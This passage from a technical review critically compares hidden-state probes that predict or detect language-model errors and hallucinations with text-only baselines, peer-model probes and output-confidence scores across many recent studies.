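Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence, while the text classifier relies on incidental features of the trivia set. That may well be right, but the comparison varies both the input and the fitting method. The direction is a simple difference of averages, whereas an optimiser fitted the text classifiers closely to the trivia data, and simple methods often transfer better than flexible ones. The same pattern appears in their baselines, where the decision trees beat logistic regression on trivia but lose to it on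 people, cities and medals, for every model. The researchers don't report a difference of averages computed on the text embeddings, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The direction fitted on trivia questions doesn't transfer to the math word problems in GSM8K. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K after the fact only raises the AUROC to between 0.55 and 0.68. A direction fitted on GSM8K itself classifies its questions with 65% to 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. The hidden states therefore do contain some information about success on word problems, but it seems to lie mostly along a different direction. The models solved only 11% to 44% of these problems, which suggests that they answered without working through the steps. The result may not hold for models that reason before answering.

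Layer choice can also matter a lot. For Llama 3.3 70B on sums, the trivia direction from layer 76 scores 0.835, which is worse than asking the model how confident it is (0.913). The trivia direction from layer 32 scores 0.979. But a researcher would need graded answers to sums to discover that layer 32 works better, and might as well use them to fit a probe on sums.

Even a forecast with a good AUROC on new questions may not be ready to use, because its cut-off may not transfer. On cities, the trivia direction ranks Ministral 8B's answers well, with an AUROC of 0.840. But with the cut-off chosen on trivia, its accuracy is only 50%, compared with 77% for a direction and cut-off fitted on cities.

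Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. These questions lie at the far negative end of the direction, beyond the ones that the models tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. However, "I don't know" counts as wrong, so these questions helped to set the direction, and a fit without them would be a stronger test. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's score highest. This fits the confidence interpretation, but the direction may instead track how famous the person is, a property of the question that probably predicts success rather well.

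### Programs and worked solutions

Early forecasts can also work well for programming, even though writing a program takes computation that the model hasn't yet done at the end of the prompt, while trivia mostly tests whether it has stored a fact. The AUROC of 0.881 in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* is for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model passed 40% of them at the first attempt.

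The probe still scores 0.842 when the linear effect of prompt length is removed from the hidden states. Length alone scores 0.657, and three nonlinear models given only the length do no better. These scores are averages over 50 random splits, with the layer chosen within each training set, so the result does not depend on one lucky split or layer.

The statistics are careful, but prompt length is a weak baseline. The study doesn't compare the probe with a classifier on the words of the problem, a text embedding, or even LiveCodeBench's own easy, medium and hard labels. A probe that only recovered those labels would probably beat prompt length comfortably.

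Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did test a word-based classifier on LiveCodeBench, but with other models. The classifier uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a question and gives rare words more weight. For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, they predicted whether at least one of five attempts would pass. The probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, TF-IDF 0.86 and 0.84, and length 0.64 and 0.61. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before answering, TF-IDF did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81). If Qwen3-4B behaves like the Qwen2.5-Coder models, a baseline that used the question's words would close most of the gap between 0.657 and 0.881.

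In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer, would lead to the right answer. For each combination of two models and three sets of maths problems, they assembled 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems. The model had solved half of them, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained a small neural network on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and compared it with a classifier that used only the text and was built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model.

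| Problems | Llama-3.1-8B: probe | Llama-3.1-8B: BERT | Mistral-7B: probe | Mistral-7B: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Chinese school exercises | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Olympiad problems | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |

The probe is more accurate in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence individually. Afzal and colleagues also measured test accuracy at every layer and appear to report the highest, which would slightly overstate the probe's accuracy. The grading adds some noise too. People graded Llama's test answers and agreed with GPT-4o mini on 91% to 95% of them, but GPT-4o mini graded all of Mistral's.

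The probe and BERT may also be predicting, in part, whether a solution will fit within the 512-token limit. Both do best on the Olympiad set, where Llama's solutions averaged 402 tokens, so many probably hit the limit. The balanced test sets also don't reflect the base rate. Llama solved only 22% of the Olympiad problems before balancing, so always predicting failure would be correct 78% of the time on the original mix.

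Neither model reasons for long by current standards. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings, and predicted whether a majority vote over five answers to a maths problem would be right. From low to high, the success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 and that of TF-IDF fell from 0.68 to 0.58. These declines would be expected if more of the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet, which only a probe during the reasoning could pick up. But a small neural network on the same hidden states scored 0.67 at medium and 0.76 at high, so some of the linear probe's decline may be due to its being linear.

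### Unanswerable questions and refusals

All of these predictors learn from graded answers. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (Du, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. Du averages the hidden states of a set of answerable prompts and measures how far a new prompt's hidden state is from that average, as one minus the cosine similarity. If the distance is large, the model's answer may be unreliable. To test this, Du wrote pairs of prompts such as "What is the 6th Fibonacci number?" and "What is the last Fibonacci number?" There were 50 pairs for maths, 30 for Python expressions and 10 for facts, and Du ran them through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

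For maths prompts, the distance separates answerable from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. Searching the models' output for phrases like "undefined" or "cannot" gives 0.63 to 0.73. Disagreement among five sampled answers gives 0.30 to 0.62, because the models often gave the same wrong answer all five times.

The AUROCs are inflated, though, because the answerable prompts help define the average that Du then compares them with, which makes them look closer to it. (Each of ten perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of about 0.32 with the average of all ten, but 0 with the average of the other nine.) Du's significance test allows for this by recomputing the average every time it shuffles the labels. In this test, the maths results are significant for all three models, with p below 0.0001. For code, where the AUROCs are 0.77 to 0.82, only one model's result is significant.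 For facts, where they are 0.66 to 0.71, no model's result is significant.

The maths result may partly reflect how the prompts are worded. The pairs are meant to match in length and form, but one pairs "What is 17 multiplied by 19?" with a version that replaces 19 with the current number of moons of Jupiter. Many of the unanswerable prompts contain words like "last", "largest" and "infinity", and Du doesn't test whether a classifier could tell the prompts apart from their words alone. The signal also peaks very early, between layers 2 and 5, and in all three models the same 19 unanswerable maths prompts lie nearer to the factual questions than to the maths ones. Du takes this agreement as evidence that the signal reflects the input and not any particular model. That seems right, and it limits how much the distance can reveal about failure. When asked for the next prime after the largest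 prime, Qwen correctly objected and Llama made something up, although the prompt lay far from the average in both.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, supplies the missing text baseline on two other question sets, using five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. On SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in subject and vocabulary, linear probes score 0.97 to 0.99, and a classifier that only counts words scores 0.87. CREPE is a fairer test because all its questions come from one Reddit forum, and some rest on a false premise. There the hidden-state predictors score 0.69 to 0.78, and word counts score 0.59. Asking the models whether the premise was sound gave 0.43 to 0.67, so the hidden states do seem to add information. Wagner also found that the hidden-state direction for answerability barely separates right answers from wrong ones when the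 question does have an answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* examines what a model does when it lacks the answer. It may refuse or *confabulate*, which means inventing an answer and stating it confidently. The study put 784 questions to three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. Some questions were well known, some were obscure and some were about events after the models' training data ended. The study compares each probe with the strongest of four text baselines, the most generous of which includes an annotator's guess at the question's difficulty. The probe's accuracy in telling refusals from wrong answers is 7.4 points higher than the best baseline's on Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 points higher on Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 points higher on Llama 3.2 3B, though the last margin is within the noise. Qwen refused only questions about recent events, so a recent year in the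 question is a strong clue to a refusal, but the probe's margin is still 9.6 points among those questions alone.

However, the probe may predict a refusal only one token before it shows in the output. The words that best match Qwen's refusal direction are variants of "as", because nearly all its refusals open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, every refusal began with a typical refusal opener, and so did three of the wrong answers. Checking the first word would therefore have caught all the refusals in the sample, with a 10% false-alarm rate. On the full set, the probe catches 83% of refusals with an 8% false-alarm rate.

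The probe's advantage in forecasting right answers depends heavily on the model. On the study's own 784 questions, the probe beats the best text baseline by only about 2 points for all three models. On two outside datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the margins are 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama but gains only 5.8 points on PopQA. When moved between datasets without refitting, Llama's probe also keeps 81% of its margin over the majority guess, while Gemma's and Qwen's do worse than the majority guess on average. One possible cause is a stage of Llama's training that teaches it to decline questions it tends to get wrong, but the study doesn't test this.

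The 25-point margin probably overstates what the hidden states add. On PopQA, the text baselines for Llama had only 131 questions of each class, hardly enough to learn which people and places Llama can answer questions about. The text classifier that beat the correctness direction on trivia had tens of thousands of questions. But Qwen's baselines were also simple and its margin was small, so weak baselines can't fully explain Llama's margin.

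### The model's state or the question's difficulty?

All of the correctness probes could be doing the same fairly boring thing, which is estimating how hard the question is. The information is certainly there. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trains linear probes to predict human difficulty ratings, and the predictions have a rank correlation with the ratings of up to 0.88 on problems from the AMC, a school maths competition, and 0.81 on competitive programming problems. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

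A model's hidden states apparently predict how hard a problem is for humans better than they predict the model's own chance of success. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested both on about 4,000 AMC problems. From the same hidden states, their probes predicted difficulty for students with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Some of that difference is noise, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from five attempts per problem. But the correlation was still only 0.64 for the two Qwen2.5-Math models, which had 50 attempts per problem.

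The probes capture more than how difficult people find a question. For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did at all three reasoning settings. But a model-specific signal can also be available outside the model's hidden states. For the Qwen2.5-Math models, TF-IDF trained on the model's own results reached a correlation of 0.47 with the success rate.

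Question-only probes can predict a good deal about whether a model will answer correctly before it produces its first token, at least for factual questions, code and fairly short maths problems. Their success doesn't show whether the prediction requires that particular model's hidden states. The within-question test can't settle this, because every attempt at a question starts from the same hidden state. Researchers need to compare the probe with an outside observer, such as a second model that reads the same question and tries to predict the first model's mistakes.

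## Controlled comparisons with predictors that lack internal access

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, built this kind of outside observer. They gave the same questions to three models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the question. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained a *self-probe* on Llama's own states and *peer probes* on Qwen's and Gemma's. Qwen and Gemma have no access to Llama's computation, so if Llama's states hold privileged information about its success, the self-probe should be more accurate than the peer probes.

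### Self-probes and peer probes

The self-probe usually has no advantage on complete test sets. Ashuach and colleagues used three datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA, Mintaka, and HotpotQA without its supporting documents) and two of maths problems (MATH and the grade-school set GSM1K). A follow-up test added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as a peer. For the follow-up, the table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus the best peer probe's, averaged over layers.

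| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Mintaka, all | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| HotpotQA, all | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| TriviaQA, disagreements | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| Mintaka, disagreements | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| HotpotQA, disagreements | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
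| MATH, disagreements | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

Only Gemma has a consistent lead on the complete sets. In the main experiment, Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so they may simply represent the questions better. On TriviaQA, another model's states could predict Llama's errors almost as well as Llama's own states did.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models' agreement was obscuring a real difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. If a peer's states contain information about the peer's own success, that information also predicts the other model's success when the two agree this often.

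Suppose a model and a peer answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 400, both are wrong on 400, and each alone is right on another 100. Suppose also that the peer's internal states reveal exactly which questions the peer will get right, but nothing specific to the model. A forecast that the model will succeed exactly when the peer does is correct for 400 of the model's 500 successes and 400 of its 500 failures, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Many real self-probes do no better. But on the 200 questions where only one of them is right, this forecast is always wrong, so its AUROC is 0. A forecast based only on how hard each question is for models in general would score about 0.5 on those 200.

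Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. They still used the probes trained on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the peer's signal. In the main experiment, which left out the 32-billion-parameter model, the self-probe now had a statistically significant lead for all three models on all three factual datasets. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave the same pattern. On maths problems, the self-probe still had no lead.

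The reported factual advantage of about 5% is the share of the gap between the best peer probe's AUROC and a perfect 1 that the self-probe closes, not five points of AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that gap, so the peer probe's AUROC is about 0.50 and the self-probe's is about 0.53. By the same calculation, all the self-probes score between roughly 0.48 and 0.57 on factual disagreements. These may well be borderline questions, which are hard to forecast by any method. The advantage looks real, but on the questions where it appears, the self-probe is only slightly better than guessing.

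Choosing the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the largest lead to 0.081. The lead is close to zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive starting around layers 10 to 15, and grows with depth. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' preferred explanation that the private signal reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact from its memory.

The disagreement test is also somewhat unfair to peer probes, because anything they pick up about the peer's own success now predicts the opposite of the other model's result. A self-probe could do better for that reason alone, even if its own model's states held no private information. But then the peer's states would have to hold private information about the peer. Since every model in the experiment takes both roles, at least some of them must have private information about their own factual recall.

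For maths, Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success depends on the structure of the problem, which any competent reader can see. Another possible reason is that the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working before answering, so their internal states at the end of the question may have held little private information. On GSM1K, the self-probes of the three smaller models even trail the best peer by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layers, but each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

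In a further experiment, Ashuach and colleagues kept only the names and nouns from each question, put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", and trained probes on the model's states for that sentence. The probes kept 75% of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. Much of the forecast for factual questions therefore seems to come from the question's topic, whether or not the model has worked out what is being asked. On MATH the probes kept 76%, perhaps because words like "eigenvalue" mark the harder topics. On GSM1K, where a problem about a savings account can be easy or hard, they fell to chance.

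### What a small text model can predict

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a much weaker observer, the sentence encoder sBERT. It has 22.7 million parameters, less than 1/300 as many as LLaMA-3-8B, the model they wanted to predict. sBERT turns a question into a vector but stores very few facts. They trained one classifier on these vectors and another, with the same design, on LLaMA's hidden states just before its answer. They treated the first classifier's score as an estimate of how well hallucinations can be predicted from the question alone, and the difference between the two scores as the contribution of LLaMA's internal state.

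They identify several shortcuts that a classifier can learn from the question alone. A model that guesses on two-way questions will be right about half the time, so recognising the format helps the classifier. Recognising the subject helps too, because LLaMA does much better in some subjects than in others. Some datasets also have incomplete answer keys. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, another correct field counts as a hallucination, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

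To reduce the shortcuts, Seo and colleagues removed two-way questions or tested on subjects absent from the training set. The table gives AUROCs for two short-answer datasets, ParaRel and Mintaka, and for Explain, which asks for longer explanations. The last column is for a predictor that uses the model's highest probabilities for the first token of its answer, after an instruction to answer in one word, instead of hidden states.

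| Questions | Sentence encoder | Probe | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, new subjects and no two-way questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.629 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.623 |

A probe scores 0.888 on ParaRel, but a tiny encoder with no access to LLaMA scores 0.826, which makes the probe's result less impressive. On new subjects, both scores fall sharply and the probe's lead on ParaRel doubles. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that probes rely more on the model's own state once the shortcuts are gone. On Explain, the lead shrinks by more than half, so it doesn't always grow on new subjects.

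The confidence column is less favorable to probes. On new subjects, confidence beats the probe on both short-answer datasets, even though it uses only output probabilities, which many providers could expose without giving access to hidden states. Combining the two raises the AUROC to 0.761 on ParaRel but lowers it slightly on Mintaka, to 0.749. Hidden states have a clear advantage only on Explain, where one word summarizes the answer poorly.

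The subtraction probably overstates what the model's own state contributes, because a larger encoder could infer more from the question, such as how obscure a person or place is. Ashuach and colleagues included an 8-billion-parameter encoder, and on factual questions the self-probe only slightly outperformed it, even on the complete test sets.

A text predictor may not need results from the model it is judging. Xiao, Patil and colleagues, in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), trained a single predictor on the past successes and failures of several models. Without further training, it beat predictors fitted specifically to models from other families, and it also worked on reasoning models. We would expect this if models largely fail on the same questions. The alternative of showing a large model similar past cases in its prompt took about 2.6 seconds per question. At that rate, one run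 over 3,511 test questions took longer than training a dedicated predictor.

### Output scores and visible features

For one-word answers, the logit margin is the obvious baseline to compare with a probe. Villuri and colleagues compared the two on 1,200 conclusions drawn from sets of premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made the other half invalid. They tested every probe on logical structures absent from its training set. The AUROCs here measure how well each score ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones.

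| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead (after rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The smallest model answered YES to every conclusion, and its main fault was a miscalibrated threshold. Its margins were all positive and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting one constant, fitted on other logical structures, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. Without these comparisons, the probe's score of 0.964 would look like evidence of knowledge that only internal access could reveal. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, still about nine points above the model's accuracy with the constant subtracted.

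A probe still scored 0.817 with the premises removed, because an edited sentence is often less plausible on its own. When the edit only swapped roles within a sentence and kept the same words, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The probe therefore seems to use some real reasoning by the model, though plausibility also accounts for a good deal of the overall score.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the concealed part shrinks as models grow. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC is 0.008 higher than the margin's, a lead barely distinguishable from zero, but the task had also become easy. The margin's AUROC was 0.980, so another predictor could add at most 0.020, and the probe added 40% of that. A harder task would better test whether the concealed part shrinks with model size.

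The maze task provides such a test for the smallest model. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge a claim about where the ant ends up. The false positions are the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer. With two or three moves, the margin scores 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six, they score 0.538 and 0.581. Hidden states add the most here when the model has partly worked out the answer, and neither predictor has much information to use when the model has barely begun.

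When a model is usually right, a probe can rank valid conclusions well without being good at flagging the model's mistakes. Qwen3-4B made 82 mistakes, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). The probe's own accuracy was 95.0%, or about 60 errors, so about 30 of its errors must have been on conclusions the model judged correctly. An alarm triggered whenever the probe disagreed with the model would therefore have gone off about 82 times, 52 of them for real mistakes. That makes it a useful monitor, since only 7% of the model's answers were wrong. The natural comparison would be a monitor that flags margins close to zero, because it needs no probe.

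The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was lower because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses. When Villuri and colleagues compared only the model's scores for those two words, its accuracy was 94.3%. A study that counted the 113 responses as reasoning failures would have trained its probe partly to predict whether the model would follow the answer format.

When the models had to write a conclusion instead of judging one, hidden states were worse predictors of failure than visible features of the text. Two other language models graded the conclusions. At 4 billion parameters, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness, scored 0.947, while the probe on hidden states scored 0.818. Adding the probe to the visible features didn't help. The models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot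 without internal access.

Those features exist only after the model has written its answer, so they should be compared with methods that detect failures rather than methods that forecast them. But even before the answer, a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every hidden-state probe on new material.

Grading also affected the comparison. Villuri and colleagues first marked a conclusion correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. On those labels, the visible features and the probe scored almost the same (0.870 and 0.856), and the probe kept its score on new material. Better grading lowered the share of conclusions marked correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and widened the gap between the two scores. The keyword labels had partly measured the form of the text, which hidden states also encode, so a probe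 could transfer well without predicting correctness.

Text can also reveal information that a researcher assumes is hidden. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model's states contain the path it decides not to take. The study needs a text baseline just as failure forecasts do. Gemma-4-31B-it read the rules of a small graph and chose between two routes, and a probe predicted which of six candidates was the second stop on the route not chosen. Sion fixed the analysis in advance and ran it once on sealed data. The probe was right on both versions of a graph in 2.0% of 293 pairs, below the 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline using seven features of the text and the model's visible choice was right on both in 19.5%.

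Sion had already discarded an earlier target because it always carried the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it without following any path. A later probe could identify the chosen route and then find the rejected one by elimination. When Sion prevented this, accuracy was 52.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. The first probe was also weak, because its representation of the candidates could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. The result is therefore little evidence about whether Gemma represents rejected routes, but it shows how easily text can outperform a probe.

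### Benchmarks that supply the answers

Many hallucination benchmarks supply a correct answer and a hallucinated one for each question, and researchers run both through the model to record its hidden states. A probe that separates the correct answers from the hallucinated ones is detecting something about text the model didn't write, and they may differ in ways unrelated to truth.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested how much this matters with 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. They ran all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and some of them on the other models. For the four datasets that supply answers, they put both the correct and the hallucinated answer in the prompt. As a control, they compared the words of the two answers with TF-IDF and used the similarity as a score. This control, which uses no hidden states, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71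 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The control needs the reference answer, which nobody has when a model is in use, so it can't serve as a monitor. Its high score suggests a problem with the dataset. Changing who writes the answers gives more direct evidence of this problem. The DRIFT probe, which uses differences between layers, scores 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers, the score fell to 0.62.

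*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports much better results on the same benchmark. Linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters score 0.997 or 0.998 on HaluEval, and between 0.904 and 1.000 on three other datasets. Each input contains only one of the two answers, so the objection that the prompt contains both does not apply. Still, there are good reasons not to treat these scores as forecasts, or even as evidence that the probes detect a model's own hallucinations.

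One possibility is that the supplied answers are easy to tell apart by their form. Aiersilan has no text-only baseline, but another of its measurements suggests this. It measures how widely the answer's last token spreads its attention over the preceding text in the model's first layer, where the model has little information beyond each token's identity and position. Yet this number alone scores 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. Word overlap or answer length could produce the same effect, and a text classifier would quickly show whether either does.

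The test sets are also small, with about 80 answers each (20% of 400 items), and Aiersilan reports the layer with the highest score. The split balances true and false answers but doesn't appear to keep both answers to a question in the same set. The perfect scores are on a synthetic dataset whose 400 items were built from only 78 facts, so the same facts very likely appear in both the training and test sets.

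Aiersilan's comparison with sampling methods is uninformative for a different reason. These methods generate new answers from the question without using the one the benchmark supplies, so they can't distinguish true supplied answers from false ones. Self-consistency and a related method based on the spread of hidden states score between 0.425 and 0.541, far below the probes. Aiersilan acknowledges the problem and attributes the low scores to the test design.

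The two studies also report very different results for nearly the same probe. A single-layer probe based on Azaria and Mitchell's method scores 0.998 on HaluEval in Aiersilan's tests but only 0.54 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's. The models differ in size, but the input format seems more likely to explain the gap, so the two HaluEval scores may come from quite different tests.

Probes do better than the text control on HaluBench, a set of question-answering tasks that Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as freely generated. On Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scores 0.915 and the single-layer probe 0.911, compared with 0.77 for the text control and 0.76 for a classifier that uses only token probabilities. Over all 12 models, both probes average 0.879, while SelfCheckGPT, which checks ten sampled answers for contradictions, averages 0.557. The probes' lead of about 0.14 over text is among the larger ones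 in this literature. But their performance hardly changes when the training set shrinks to 20 examples, so the difference they detect may be fairly crude, and a stronger text classifier might find it too.

Some of the study's figures also conflict. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in the main results but 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. On HaluEval it scores 0.96, 0.91 or 0.64, depending on the table. The broad warning about supplied answers doesn't depend on any one of these numbers, but small differences between methods are probably weak evidence that one is better.

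### Opposite results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a harder benchmark because its responses are real model output. Six models answered questions, summarised articles and turned data into text using supplied documents, and human annotators marked every passage that the documents didn't support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detection from hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports 0.879 to 0.894. Its linear probe uses hidden states from a separate "observer" model that reads the documents, the question and the finished response, rather than from the models that wrote the responses.

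| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 400 | 15,090 |
| Test responses | 100 | 2,700 |
| Labels | RAGTruth's human annotations | RAGTruth's human annotations; one unsupported passage counts as a failure |
| Source of hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B, at 4-bit precision | Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 16-bit precision |
| Depth of the layers | 60% to 85% (DRIFT) | Near the middle |
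| AUROC of supervised probes | 0.46–0.47 (DRIFT and the single-layer probe) | 0.879–0.894 |

The small test set can't explain the conflict by itself. With 100 responses, about 31 of them failures, a predictor that guessed at random would usually have an AUROC between 0.38 and 0.62. The low scores are therefore compatible with a weak signal, but a probe whose true AUROC was 0.88 would almost never score 0.47.

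The small training set is a better explanation. For Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT has 49,164 input features and only 400 training examples. Rathmayr and colleagues found overfitting even with 15,090 examples. Their probes on the full hidden states ranked the training responses almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 0.9995, but scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Compressing each state to 512 numbers, or penalising large weights more heavily, closed most of the gap. In a separate experiment with 5,000 training responses, the scores were 0.733 to 0.803. They didn't test as few as 400, but the scores were clearly lower with less training data.

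Their probes also read different parts of the model. Averaging over all response tokens beat reading a single token by at least 0.07 at every layer they tried, and the middle layers beat the last one by 0.054 to 0.078. When they accidentally trained and tested a probe at different numerical precisions, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's single-layer probe uses only the last token, but DRIFT averages over the response and still scores 0.47, so these choices can explain only part of the difference.

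A simpler problem may be that the labels don't match the responses being tested. The annotators labelled responses from six models, and Llama-3.3-70B isn't one of them. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu had Llama read the existing responses, it was an observer too, and the two studies used the same kind of hidden states. But they describe RAGTruth as a dataset on which the model responds freely. If Llama wrote new responses, the old labels would not apply to them, and any method would be expected to score near 0.5. Their description doesn't make clear which they did.

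Other results also suggest that methods can beat chance on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues list earlier studies with AUROCs of 0.803 to 0.857 on parts of the benchmark, including 0.803 for Azaria and Mitchell's method, which scores 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that no method exceeded 0.57, but their results table includes a 0.78 for a probe on how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. Their finding that every method is near chance therefore seems to reflect their particular test more than a limit on detection.

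The hidden-state probes of Rathmayr and colleagues also have only a small lead over a predictor that reads text alone. LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters trained on the same annotations, scores 0.864 on the same responses. The best probe scores 0.030 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.045. Averaging the two predictors' outputs raises the score to 0.924, so the probe does pick up errors that the text classifier misses, especially in summaries, where the probe scores 0.838 and the classifier 0.746.

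The probe also does much better than asking the observer directly. Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, which gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. They used one untuned prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap. Response length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but it explains little of the probe's success. When they compare responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC falls only from 0.894 to 0.881.

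Differences between the six models that wrote the responses inflate the main score somewhat. Unsupported material appeared in 9.3% of GPT-4's responses and 55.8% of Mistral-7B's, so a probe scores higher if it detects which kind of model wrote the text. When AUROC is calculated separately for each model's responses, it averages 0.857 for the best probe and 0.826 for the text classifier. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's responses out of the training set, the probe's performance on those responses changed by about 0.02 at most.

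Rathmayr and colleagues' result is detection rather than prediction, and the signal seems to come from the response itself. At the last token before the response begins, their probes score 0.522 to 0.524, close to guessing. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train probes under the same conditions on the hidden states of the models that wrote the responses, so it remains unknown whether the model that wrote a response has any advantage over one that only reads it.

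## Tests on new tasks, benchmarks and languages

A monitor in use will encounter subjects, formats and languages that its training data didn't cover. To estimate how accurate it will be on them, researchers fit a predictor on one dataset and score it, unchanged, on another. They should test predictions based on output probabilities the same way, because a probe that loses accuracy on new data may still be the better choice if those predictions lose more.

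### Near chance outside the training set

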